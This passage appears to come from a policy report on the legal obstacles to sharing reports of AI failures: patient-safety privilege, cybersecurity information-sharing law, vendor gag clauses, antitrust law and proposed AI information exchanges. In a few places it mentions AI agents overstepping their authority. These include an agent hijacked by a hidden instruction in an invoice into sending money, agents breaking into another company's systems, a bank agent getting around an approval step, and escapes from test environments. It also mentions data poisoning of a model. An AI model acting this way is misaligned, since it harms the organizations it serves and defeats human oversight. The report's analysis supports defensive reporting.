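The privilege does not cover the underlying facts. Medical records, billing records and anything the hospital keeps separately from its PSO reporting remain open to discovery. For an AI scribe, discoverable records would normally include the signed note, any recording of the visit and the software's logs. A nurse who saw the error can still testify about it.

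Courts have also refused to protect records that a hospital must keep for some other reason. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court held that the privilege did not cover an incident report that state rules required. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents, and in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017) the state's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not withhold such records by placing them in its PSO system. Federal guidance from 2016 excludes from the privilege material that a provider prepares to meet an outside obligation.

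Under these decisions, a new duty to report AI incidents could shrink the privilege. If a state required hospitals to report AI incidents, those reports would probably lose the protection that a voluntary report to a PSO has now. A hospital could still keep its separate analysis privileged, but it would have to be careful about which document served which purpose.

The Act also restricts who can receive privileged material from a hospital. One provider may send it to another to improve safety, but only after removing details that directly identify patients and providers. The product's name can stay because the Act protects providers and patients, not vendors. ECRI's Problem Reporting Network is separate from its PSO, so a hospital that wants the privilege should check which one it is reporting to.

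Banks, law firms and software companies cannot use the 2005 Act at all, because it protects only reports from health care providers.

### What the 2015 cybersecurity law covers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers companies in every industry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), it lets private organizations share information about cyber threats with each other and with the federal government if they first remove personal information. It protects them from liability for sharing, including under antitrust law, and exempts what they share from public records laws.

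The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 would be a good model for AI failures, but it applies only to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures." An indicator is information needed to identify, for example, a security vulnerability, a way to defeat a security control, or another feature of a cybersecurity threat. A threat is an action that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm a computer system or the information in it. In the government's automated sharing program, an indicator is something that "suggests an attack is imminent or is currently underway," or that one may already have succeeded.

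Four AI failures show how this works:

- A hidden instruction in an invoice makes a bank's agent send money to a criminal. This is an attack, so a description of the instruction should qualify.
- Another company's AI agent breaks into a firm's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The victim could probably share the server addresses and methods, even though no human intended the attack.
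- A bank's own agent gets around an approval step. This is unclear. The weakness in the approval step may count as a vulnerability, but the bank gave the agent access to the system.
- A scribe invents a dose, or a sepsis model drifts because its patients have changed. Neither is likely to qualify. The software does harm the accuracy of the information, but nobody is making an unauthorized effort to do so.

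The government has tried to clarify the statute's definitions. CISA's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance April 2024 Update* (2024) reports that officials added more examples in 2020 and further clarifications in 2024. But guidance cannot extend those definitions to ordinary software errors.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI and Congress could add new definitions or use more general language. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. Daniel thought the existing definitions could arguably cover "a lot of what we need for AI" but wanted an update that included things like distillation attacks. Those attacks also come from an adversary, so even this update might leave out hallucinations.

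The Act creates no duty to act on a warning, which should reassure deployers that worry about receiving one. It also leaves private contracts in force, so a vendor could still enforce a confidentiality clause against a customer that shared a real threat indicator.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress passed the 2015 Act for ten years and has not agreed on a long-term renewal. The Act has instead depended on short extensions in funding bills:

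- October 1, 2025: the Act lapsed, during a government shutdown.
- November 12, 2025: Congress extended it through the end of January, as McDonald Hopkins' *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* recounts.
- February 3, 2026: a few days after that extension ran out, a new law renewed the Act through September. The renewal reached back to the original expiration date, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.
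- September 2, 2026: another law moved the expiration to December 11.

As of December 6, 2026, the Act was still in force but due to expire on December 11. KFBK News Radio's *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th* (2026) reported that Congress had not resolved the government funding deadline, which fell on the same day. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) thought the most likely outcome was another temporary funding bill, and senators were discussing one that would last until February or March. Earlier temporary funding bills also extended the Act, so this one may do the same.

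A longer renewal has support from both parties, the administration and 35 business groups. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House put a ten-year extension into its annual defense bill and the Senate did not. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act. He will support a long extension only if it includes an amendment to stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

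The lapses give some idea of how much legal protection matters. The Congressional Research Service had warned that without the Act, companies might become less willing to share, and the exchange of threat information might even collapse. But Daniel told Roll Call there had not been "too much change," though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more.

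This suggests that companies with an established habit of sharing will continue for a while without assured protection, perhaps partly because they expected Congress to restore it. An AI failure network would be in a weaker position because most of its members would be new to sharing such reports, and their lawyers could not tell them whether the Act would still apply in a month. Information that companies shared before a lapse does stay protected afterward.

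### The government's protected forum

Some executives prefer to discuss a problem before anyone writes it down. For nearly two decades, they could do so with officials at the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which brought government agencies together with the owners of banks, hospitals, power grids and other essential services. The Department of Homeland Security renewed the council's charter in April 2023 (*Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter*, Federal Register, 2023) but canceled the council in March 2025.

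HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* explains that CIPAC operated outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires government advisory committees to hold open meetings and publish their records. An official quoted on the blog of Paubox, an email security company, called CIPAC a "very counted-on liability shield" that allowed chief executives to speak openly with each other.

The department announced a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), in a Federal Register notice on July 1, 2026. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes the notice, in which the secretary "hereby exempts ANCHOR-CI from The Federal Advisory Committee Act." CIPAC had the same exemption, although CyberScoop presents it as a difference between the two.

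Sources disagree about whether ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's legal protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the notice omits CIPAC's liability protections, which had let executives discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure. Jennifer Lyn Walker of the water industry's information-sharing center, quoted in WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration*, found their absence concerning. But FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections.

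They may mean different things by "protections." The statute that authorizes such councils lets the secretary exempt them from the open-meetings law but does not let the secretary block lawsuits against the companies that attend. Much of what executives called a liability shield may therefore have been privacy and an understanding that nobody would use what they said against them. ANCHOR-CI keeps the legal basis for the privacy. Its notice does not restore the understanding, and executives who felt abandoned when the department closed CIPAC may not rely on one again.

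The new councils also give the government more control. FDD notes that industries chose their own representatives under CIPAC, while the director of CISA has the final say over ANCHOR-CI's members. The councils will include law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so a bank might hesitate to describe a failure that prosecutors might investigate.

Some of ANCHOR-CI's councils will cover several sectors, so it could be useful if attackers exploited the same frontier model at banks, hospitals and power companies. It is poorly suited to reports of an AI scribe's mistakes, because its purpose is the security and resilience of critical infrastructure.

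Companies can also send written information to CISA under its Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program. CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions* says the government shields validated submissions from public records requests and from use in civil litigation or regulation. The program has a similar limit for AI, because the information must relate to the security of critical infrastructure. It also protects only what a company gives the government, so it would not cover an email from one hospital to another.

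EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the White House's AI task force met on November 12 and discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The task force adopted no rule, and its discussion was about attacks, so it is unclear whether any protection would cover reports of ordinary AI errors.

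### What vendor contracts forbid

A hospital that is fully protected from lawsuits might still have agreed in its vendor contract not to disclose failures. Software contracts often define performance data, documentation and screenshots as confidential. Some also forbid customers to publish test results. These bans are known as DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist whose benchmarks Oracle objected to in the 1980s. Database companies have used them since then.

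Courts do not always enforce clauses that restrict what customers can publish about a product. In 2003 a New York court stopped the security company Network Associates from telling customers that they could not publish reviews or test results without its permission. The court found the wording deceptive because it suggested that some law or regulation backed the restriction. That reason was fairly narrow, and a hospital could not safely assume that a court would strike down a clause its own lawyers had negotiated.

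Medical records software has the best-known history of gag clauses. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, warned that contracts were discouraging hospitals from sharing safety information and urged that hospitals be free to share it. In 2015 *Politico* obtained 11 contracts between health systems and large vendors of this software. All but one contained a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public. Hospitals therefore could not be sure they were allowed to show each other the software's faults, even though federal subsidies had helped pay for it.

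Congress responded with a provision in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. A records developer that wants federal certification may not restrict what people say about its software's usability, security or interoperability, or about their experience of using it. The regulation that put this into effect in 2020 allows a few exceptions, such as letting a vendor restrict discussion of parts of the software that users do not see and protect its intellectual property. But the vendor cannot apply these restrictions to reports of hazards made to a government agency, an accreditor or a PSO.

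The rule applies only to developers of certified health software. A contract for an ambient scribe can still contain a gag clause if the vendor has no certified product, and so can a bank's or law firm's contract for a frontier model.

HTI-5, the latest proposed overhaul of the federal certification rules, could narrow the protection in practice. The Department of Health and Human Services proposed it in December 2025 to reduce regulation, and it would remove more than half of the certification criteria. HTI-5 cannot repeal the ban on gag clauses, because Congress wrote the ban into the Cures Act. But if lighter certification leads some vendors to stop certifying a product, their customers could lose the ban's protection. The proposal would also drop a requirement that certified developers give users standard information about AI tools in their records software, which would leave hospitals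 more dependent on learning from each other.

A deployer can try to solve the problem before it signs a contract. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to choose vendors that will be open about known risks, and to require clear notice of version changes that may affect patient safety. A hospital could also ask for an explicit right to share safety information with other customers, a patient safety organization (PSO) and the authorities. Large hospital systems may get such a clause, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

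### A scribe that invents doses

Suppose a hospital pharmacist notices that an AI scribe wrote "50 milligrams" in a note although the doctor had named only the drug. A search finds 14 notes with invented doses, 12 of which doctors corrected before signing. Two patients received the wrong amount, and one fainted and broke a wrist. The scribe's vendor sells no certified software, and its contract makes performance information confidential.

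| Whom the hospital tells | Protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The two patients | None | Whatever staff tell them may support a claim |
| A PSO | The 2005 Act's privilege | The notes, recordings, logs and any report that state law requires |
| Other hospitals, through its PSO process | The same privilege, if the report does not identify patients or providers | The same records, and possibly a claim by the vendor |
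| Other hospitals, in an email or user group | None | The message itself, and a possible claim by the vendor |
| ECRI's Problem Reporting Network | ECRI's promise of confidentiality | Probably the report, if a court orders someone to produce it |
| Health-ISAC | The members' own rules | The report, since the 2015 Act probably does not apply |
| The vendor | The contract's confidentiality terms | The complaint, which a plaintiff or agency could demand from either company |

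The hospital should first correct the notes and tell the two patients what happened. They may need treatment, and the privilege gives the hospital no reason to hide this from them. The hospital should also save the recordings and logs. A court could penalize it for deleting evidence when a lawsuit is likely, and the vendor may need the files to find the cause.

The hospital can then send its analysis to the PSO, which can warn other hospitals about the product by name without revealing which hospital reported it. This protects the hospital well, but the warning has to wait until the PSO acts on the report. Staff who want to warn colleagues the same afternoon would probably have to send a message that gives only the facts and isn't privileged, and risk a complaint from the vendor about the contract.

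The hospital may generally share privileged material with the maker of a product that the FDA regulates, but an ambient scribe is usually not a device. It is therefore safer to send the scribe's vendor a separate notice that gives the version, the dates and examples without patients' names, and leaves out the privileged analysis.

The patient with the broken wrist can still obtain the signed note, the recording and the logs, and question the pharmacist. The patient probably cannot get the hospital's analysis of why the scribe failed or its PSO report about the other 13 notes. Those 13 notes are not privileged, but the patient's lawyer would have to know to ask for them, and other patients' privacy would complicate the request.

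### Whether to create a new safe harbor

The scribe example suggests that the safe harbor Joyce and colleagues favor could give hospitals added legal protection when they quickly warn their peers, even if the vendor's contract forbids the warning. It would help banks and law firms more, since the 2005 Act doesn't cover them.

Opponents can reply that a safe harbor would protect careless organizations as well as candid ones. Suppose the hospital had known about the invented doses for six months and kept using the scribe because it saved doctors an hour a day. Its reports would be the best evidence of negligence. If the law hid them, an injured patient might lose a case they should have won, and other hospitals would have less reason to avoid doing the same.

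This objection is stronger for AI than for many medical errors. A patient can see that a surgeon operated on the wrong knee. But if an AI scribe erroneously adds a dose to a patient's note, the patient sees only that note, and the error looks like the doctor's. The evidence that the tool was at fault, and that the hospital knew, may be a pattern across many patients that appears only in the reports. Privilege over those reports could therefore withhold the whole basis of the patient's claim, whereas in the surgical case it would withhold only some analysis.

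On the other hand, if the hospital's lawyers advise staff not to write a report, a plaintiff has no report to use. Whether a safe harbor helps injured people overall depends on how many additional reports it would prompt, and nobody seems to have measured this for AI. Experience with the 2015 Act suggests that the number may be small among organizations that already share and larger among newcomers.

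A narrower law could avoid most of the conflict. It could stop plaintiffs from using a warning as an admission of fault, and stop vendors from enforcing gag clauses against it, while leaving every log, recording and original record open to discovery. Protection could depend on prompt reporting, as aviation's limited immunity does. It could also end if the deployer kept using the tool without reasonable precautions or failed to tell the people harmed. The hospital that waited six months would therefore have no protection. Warning others the same afternoon would carry less legal risk than it does now.

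The conditions would keep some deployers from reporting failures, because a lawyer could not promise in advance that a court would find their precautions reasonable. But without the conditions, injured patients would have to bear the cost of their injuries so that others could be warned.

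## Competition law

Organizations that warn each other about a faulty AI tool are often competitors, and antitrust lawyers worry when competitors exchange information. If two banks tell each other what they plan to charge for loans next month, both can charge more without fear of losing customers to the other, even if they never make an explicit deal. Sharing prices can also help buyers coordinate, since hospitals that know what the others pay for an AI scribe may find it easier to hold out for the same price.

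In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal "per se," so companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason," which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. Exchanges of information usually fall under the rule of reason, though they can be evidence of a secret deal on prices. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

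The legal risk of an exchange depends heavily on its details. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against oil companies that had shared salary data. The court considered how current and specific the data was and whether the public could see it. Two-year-old figures averaged across 50 companies are little help in predicting what any one of them will do next. Having a third party collect the data and release only averages also reduces the risk, but it is not a complete defense. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a data company, alleging that its detailed reports helped meat processors raise prices.

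Most reports of AI failures look harmless by these standards. A hospital's report that its AI scribe invented a dose after the May update doesn't reveal what the hospital charges. But some reports reveal more than intended. If a bank reports that its credit model offered 6% loans to borrowers who should have paid 9%, it has told its rivals how it prices risk. The bank could leave out the rates and report only that the model misread one field in the application.

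### When deployers compare products

Suppose twelve hospitals share their error data and find that one AI scribe invents a dose once in every 2,000 notes and another once in every 10,000. If each hospital then decides for itself which scribe to use, competition probably works better than before, because the buyers know more about quality. If the hospitals agree not to renew the first scribe's contract until its error rate falls, they have formed what antitrust lawyers call a group boycott. It makes little difference if some of the hospitals are in different cities and don't compete for patients, because the law also protects competition among buyers.

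Courts do not automatically condemn every boycott. Since the 1985 Supreme Court decision *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, they have often asked first whether the group has market power or controls something the excluded company needs. A dozen small clinics probably would not meet that test, but a network that included most of the country's hospitals might. If the hospitals were also holding out for a lower price, a court could treat the agreement as price-fixing by buyers.

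Concern for safety is a weak defense. An engineers' society once forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. Hospitals could better argue that buyers choose more wisely when they know how often a product fails. But this argument justifies sharing failure rates, which hospitals can do without agreeing on what to buy.

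In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that the American Gas Association had unfairly denied its burner a seal of approval after testing its safety, and that gas companies in the association would not supply gas to anyone who used the burner. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because of the joint refusal to supply gas. An AI network can reduce the risk of a similar claim by leaving every member free to use a product that performed badly.

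Recommendations are less clear-cut. A recommendation such as "Stop using version 4 for children until the vendor fixes it" could prevent an injury, and an independent body such as ECRI can give clinical reasons for it. The same recommendation would be legally riskier if the product's customers had voted on it, and riskier still if the network checked whether everyone complied. A network that asks members what they did about each warning should therefore explain that they are free to ignore it, and perhaps release only the totals of their answers.

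Hospitals that all switch off a dangerous tool on the same afternoon should face little risk under competition law. Similar behavior is not illegal without an agreement, and each hospital has its own obvious reason to protect its patients.

### When developers share safety findings

Among developers, the bigger danger is an agreement to delay or withhold products. If one developer tells another that its next model, due in March, failed a test of whether it would help with cyberattacks, the other learns something useful about safety but also that it may have more time to release its own model. The first developer could share the test and the weakness without mentioning the release date.

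Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies antitrust law to four versions of a plan in which developers pause work after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- Each developer decides alone to pause. This raises little concern because nobody has agreed to anything.
- The developers sign a contract to pause together. A court could well treat it as a per se illegal restriction of output.
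- Each developer promises a shared auditor that it will pause if any developer's model fails. This may work like a joint restriction, although an independent auditor and objective tests would improve the developers' chances of getting rule-of-reason treatment.
- A law requires the pause. Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers sued the companies within a week over the alleged agreement, arguing that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, and the case is not about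 sharing reports of failures.

### What US agencies have said

The most reassuring official document is the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, from April 2014. The agencies wrote that they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. They would consider the purpose of the exchange, the nature of the information and the likely effect on competition. Information about attacks, such as a piece of malware's digital fingerprint, is usually technical and very different from pricing information.

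This reasoning should extend to descriptions of AI errors, which are about as technical. But AI failures usually involve a particular vendor's product, and on that subject the agencies' earlier advice is more cautious. The statement relies on a letter that the Justice Department sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted energy companies to share information about vulnerabilities and attacks. The department had no objection, partly because participants would not discuss equipment prices or recommend a vendor. In 1998 it had also approved exchanges about fixing the Year 2000 bug, a flaw in how older software stored dates, but it warned one group that it would be concerned if members used the program as cover for an agreement not to deal with certain suppliers.

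The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which will expire on December 11 unless Congress renews it, goes further than a policy statement because it also binds courts and private plaintiffs. Under the Act, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or by helping each other with a cybersecurity threat. The Act expressly does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of price information or competitive plans. If banks learned that attackers were exploiting a vendor's AI agent, they could share the details, but the Act would not protect an agreement to stop buying the agent.

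The Justice Department also withdrew the agencies' 1996 statements on health care in February 2023, and the FTC followed that July. The statements had given hospitals some unusually concrete rules. Hospitals could normally take part in a survey of prices or costs if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five providers, none of which accounted for more than 25% of it. Joint purchasing was normally safe if the group bought less than 35% of all sales of the product and the purchases cost less than 20% of each member's revenue. The department thought such fixed rules were too permissive, partly because modern software can extract more from old or pooled data.

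In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had included "safety zones," such as one for groups with no more than 20% of a market. The 2014 cybersecurity statement cites both withdrawn documents, so a lawyer would probably be less confident relying on it now.

The agencies have started work on a replacement. DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) reports that they opened an inquiry on February 23, 2026. Williams Mullen's *New antitrust collaboration guidelines comment deadline approaches* gives May 21 as the deadline for comments and expects the new guidance to cover several kinds of health care collaboration. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the guidelines should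 address. No replacement appears to have come out by early December.

A network can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on its plans. The department may reply that it does not currently intend to sue, say that it would sue, or decline to state its intentions. A favorable letter does not prevent private plaintiffs from suing or the department from changing its position. But if a network of deployers received one, it would be valuable because other networks could copy its rules.

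The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 limits the liability of competitors that contract to do joint research and notify the antitrust agencies. Courts must judge their joint work under the rule of reason, and private plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses rather than triple that amount. The Act covers the systematic study of "observable facts" and the exchange of research information, so a registry that studies AI failures might qualify. It does not cover agreements about what members will buy.

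### Europe

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors use similar factors but are stricter in some ways. Exchanging plans for future prices can break the law even without proof that prices rose. A single disclosure can be enough, because the Commission presumes that a company that stays in the market will use sensitive information it receives from a rival, unless it objects to the disclosure or reports it. The guidelines also cover information that passes through a shared supplier, so an AI vendor that runs a user group for banks should be careful not to pass one bank's plans to another.

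An EU case against German carmakers helps show where technical cooperation becomes illegal. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had met to develop systems for cleaning diesel exhaust. In 2021 the Commission found that they had also agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, and spared Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to their work on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid or on shared dosing software. By analogy, AI developers could probably build a safety test together, but not agree to limit themselves to the minimum score.

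### Proposals for an exemption

Felstead favors a US exemption for AI safety modeled on the antitrust clause of the 2015 Act. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would let companies exchange information or assistance "relating to a frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or mitigate that risk. The agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise allow. The operative clause is not limited to developers, so it might protect a bank that reports a dangerous fault in a frontier model. Whether it would protect a hospital that reports a made-up dose in an AI system's output depends on how the bill defines a frontier model risk.

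Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make a narrower argument for more protection. They point out that existing antitrust safe harbors may not cover reports of attacks peculiar to machine learning, such as data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data. In one case, a security researcher put malicious text in public code repositories, and the model DeepSeek R1 learned from it. Posting text on a public site may not involve breaking into anything, so it is unclear whether it counts as the "unauthorized effort" that the 2015 Act requires.

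Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to create an explicit safe harbor for such reports. The department could encourage sharing, but it probably could not stop private antitrust suits without legislation from Congress.

A law from 1998 might be a better model for deployers than the 2015 Act. That October, Congress passed a temporary antitrust exemption for companies that shared information to correct or avoid Year 2000 failures. The exemption covered ordinary software faults, not just those caused by an attacker, but it did not protect agreements to boycott anyone, divide markets, or fix prices or output. A similar law for AI failures would protect the twelve hospitals when they compared error rates, but not if they agreed to stop using the scribe.

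Opponents say exemptions invite collusion. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September 2026 that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving his own opinion and did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked for antitrust permission to coordinate a slowdown. Ferguson worried that new rules would keep challengers out while the exemption let established companies cooperate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

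Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But the Chamber had asked about coordinating the release of new capabilities, as had the companies Ferguson was criticizing. These objections are much weaker against a law that protects only the exchange of technical facts and leaves joint decisions subject to antitrust law.

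### How large the barrier is

The legal risk of sharing technical reports of failures is probably small. ISACs have operated under ordinary antitrust law for more than two decades, and for most of that time the 2015 Act did not exist or had only recently passed. Even Felstead, who wants an exemption, thinks courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that frontier developers have more room to cooperate than one might conclude from the debate.

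Well-known cases against safety or technical bodies tend to involve worse conduct than sharing information. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), officials of a society that wrote boiler safety codes helped produce a letter suggesting that a company's safety device was dangerous. One of the officials worked for a dominant rival manufacturer, which used the letter to discourage the company's customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable. A network for sharing AI failures runs the same risk if a vendor's employee helps decide what it says about a competing product. The network should keep vendors' employees out of decisions about competing products and let the criticized vendor respond.

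Fear of a lawsuit can still delay a network. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement took about a year to prepare. Small clinics could not afford that much legal work, so they would do better to join a body that already has antitrust rules than to write their own.

From safest to riskiest, the main kinds of exchange are roughly:

1. An independent custodian describes a technical fault and names the product and version, but not the organization that reported it.
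2. A registry publishes failure rates pooled from many sites, and each site can see only its own results.
3. Deployers tell each other directly what failed and which precautions they took.
4. Deployers discuss failure rates together with the prices they pay or their plans to renew.
5. Developers share test results for unreleased models along with their launch dates.
6. Deployers agree not to buy a product, or developers agree to delay one.

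## The AI-ISAC and SAFE proposals

In July 2025 the US government called for an AI-ISAC, and in August 2026 a group of technology companies published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Neither appears to have opened yet. Both would handle mainly technical facts, so competition law should be a fairly small obstacle.

### The AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors, such as banking, energy and health care. Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. The government's center is separate from a private organization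 that used the name AI-ISAC in 2024.

AI companies would probably use the center to exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then warn businesses about things like autonomous malware or weaknesses in AI models. A hospital or bank would mostly receive information, such as a warning that attackers had found a way to trick a particular model. Nothing in the center's stated purpose suggests that deployers would use it to tell each other how well their own AI tools work.

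By February 2026 the plan was a "pre-decisional memo," Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said in Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Andersen knew of no launch date. Officials were still considering several options and how to balance government and industry leadership. They hoped to avoid duplicating what companies were already doing and to design the center well enough that industry would not later create "a separate, parallel group." The center does not appear to have launched in the ten months since.

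### Gold Eagle and the White House task force

Meanwhile, the government opened a different channel, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A June 2026 executive order told the Treasury to set it up, and the White House launched it in mid-July as Gold Eagle. A Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), describes a coordination group that seems to be the same thing. Leading AI developers and providers of essential services share the vulnerabilities they have found so that they don't duplicate each other's work. The group includes developers of open-source models, whom the White House did not name.

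The clearinghouse coordinates the scanning of software, finds and confirms flaws, and helps decide which patches should go out first, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Setting priorities could matter a lot to a small organization. If AI scanners find 500 flaws in the software a rural hospital uses and its staff can patch 20 a week, the work will take 25 weeks, so the hospital needs to know which flaws to patch first. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought Gold Eagle could help set priorities, though they also thought the government had oversold it.

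Gold Eagle mainly coordinates fixes and does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, officials had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The initiative deals with flaws that AI finds in software, so a hospital whose AI scribe invents doses would probably have nothing to send.

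CISA's role has since become less clear. In August, Kapko reported for CyberScoop that Andersen, by then the agency's acting director, had praised Gold Eagle for providing a "unifying function" for vulnerability reporting. In October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that will coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. Geller found no sign of CISA in the project (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). CISA was still missing a month later, and experts warned that without it the group could struggle in its work with infrastructure operators (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

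CISA helped write October's voluntary practices on AI incidents, so it is still somewhat involved. But its parent department, Homeland Security, was supposed to lead the AI-ISAC, and the White House now seems to be focusing elsewhere. Hoefer and EconoTimes describe the task force's work on reporting, which has dealt with incidents at AI developers and AI-powered attacks on critical industries. Neither effort is aimed at deployers whose own tools go wrong.

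### Whether AI needs its own center

The IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing center, thinks the government should not create a separate one for AI. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use. Nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or custom malware, and part of an ISAC's job is to look at all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most. The IT-ISAC already has forums on AI threats, other centers monitor them too, and the National Council of ISACs lets the centers exchange what they learn. Officials can already use these channels to share any intelligence they have about AI threats.

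The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new center could compete with it for members and reports. Still, its argument is convincing when AI is only the attacker's tool. If criminals use AI to write better phishing emails to hospitals, Health-ISAC's members need to know what the emails look like and whom they target, but it hardly matters to them that a language model wrote the emails.

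The argument is weaker when the AI system is the target or the cause. A hidden instruction that works against one frontier model may work at every hospital, bank and law firm that uses that model. Sector centers could pass a warning along, but none receives reports from every industry. Officials want a center for AI because they see AI security as an issue that affects every sector.

AI companies may also get their own sector. Bob Kolasky, a former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop in August 2026 that he expects the government eventually to designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic as critical infrastructure. An ISAC for AI developers would then be much less unusual. But Kolasky thinks it will still be important to understand how each sector uses and depends on AI, and the existing centers are better placed to do that.

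### What SAFE would require

Industry proposed its own exchange while the government was still deciding. In late July 2026, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) describes as an effort to build an "open defense stack for agents." On August 4, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, published the alliance's draft of SAFE for comment. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The alliance had more than 120 members when the draft was published.

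SAFE would be open to deployers as well as AI developers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* reports that government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers." Joining would be voluntary, but members would agree to report when an AI system:

- accesses or exploits another organization's system without authorization;
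- breaches confidential information; or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized.

Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to report an incident even if everyone involved thought the agent was in a simulation. The proposal states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." This rule would cover the summer's escapes from test environments.

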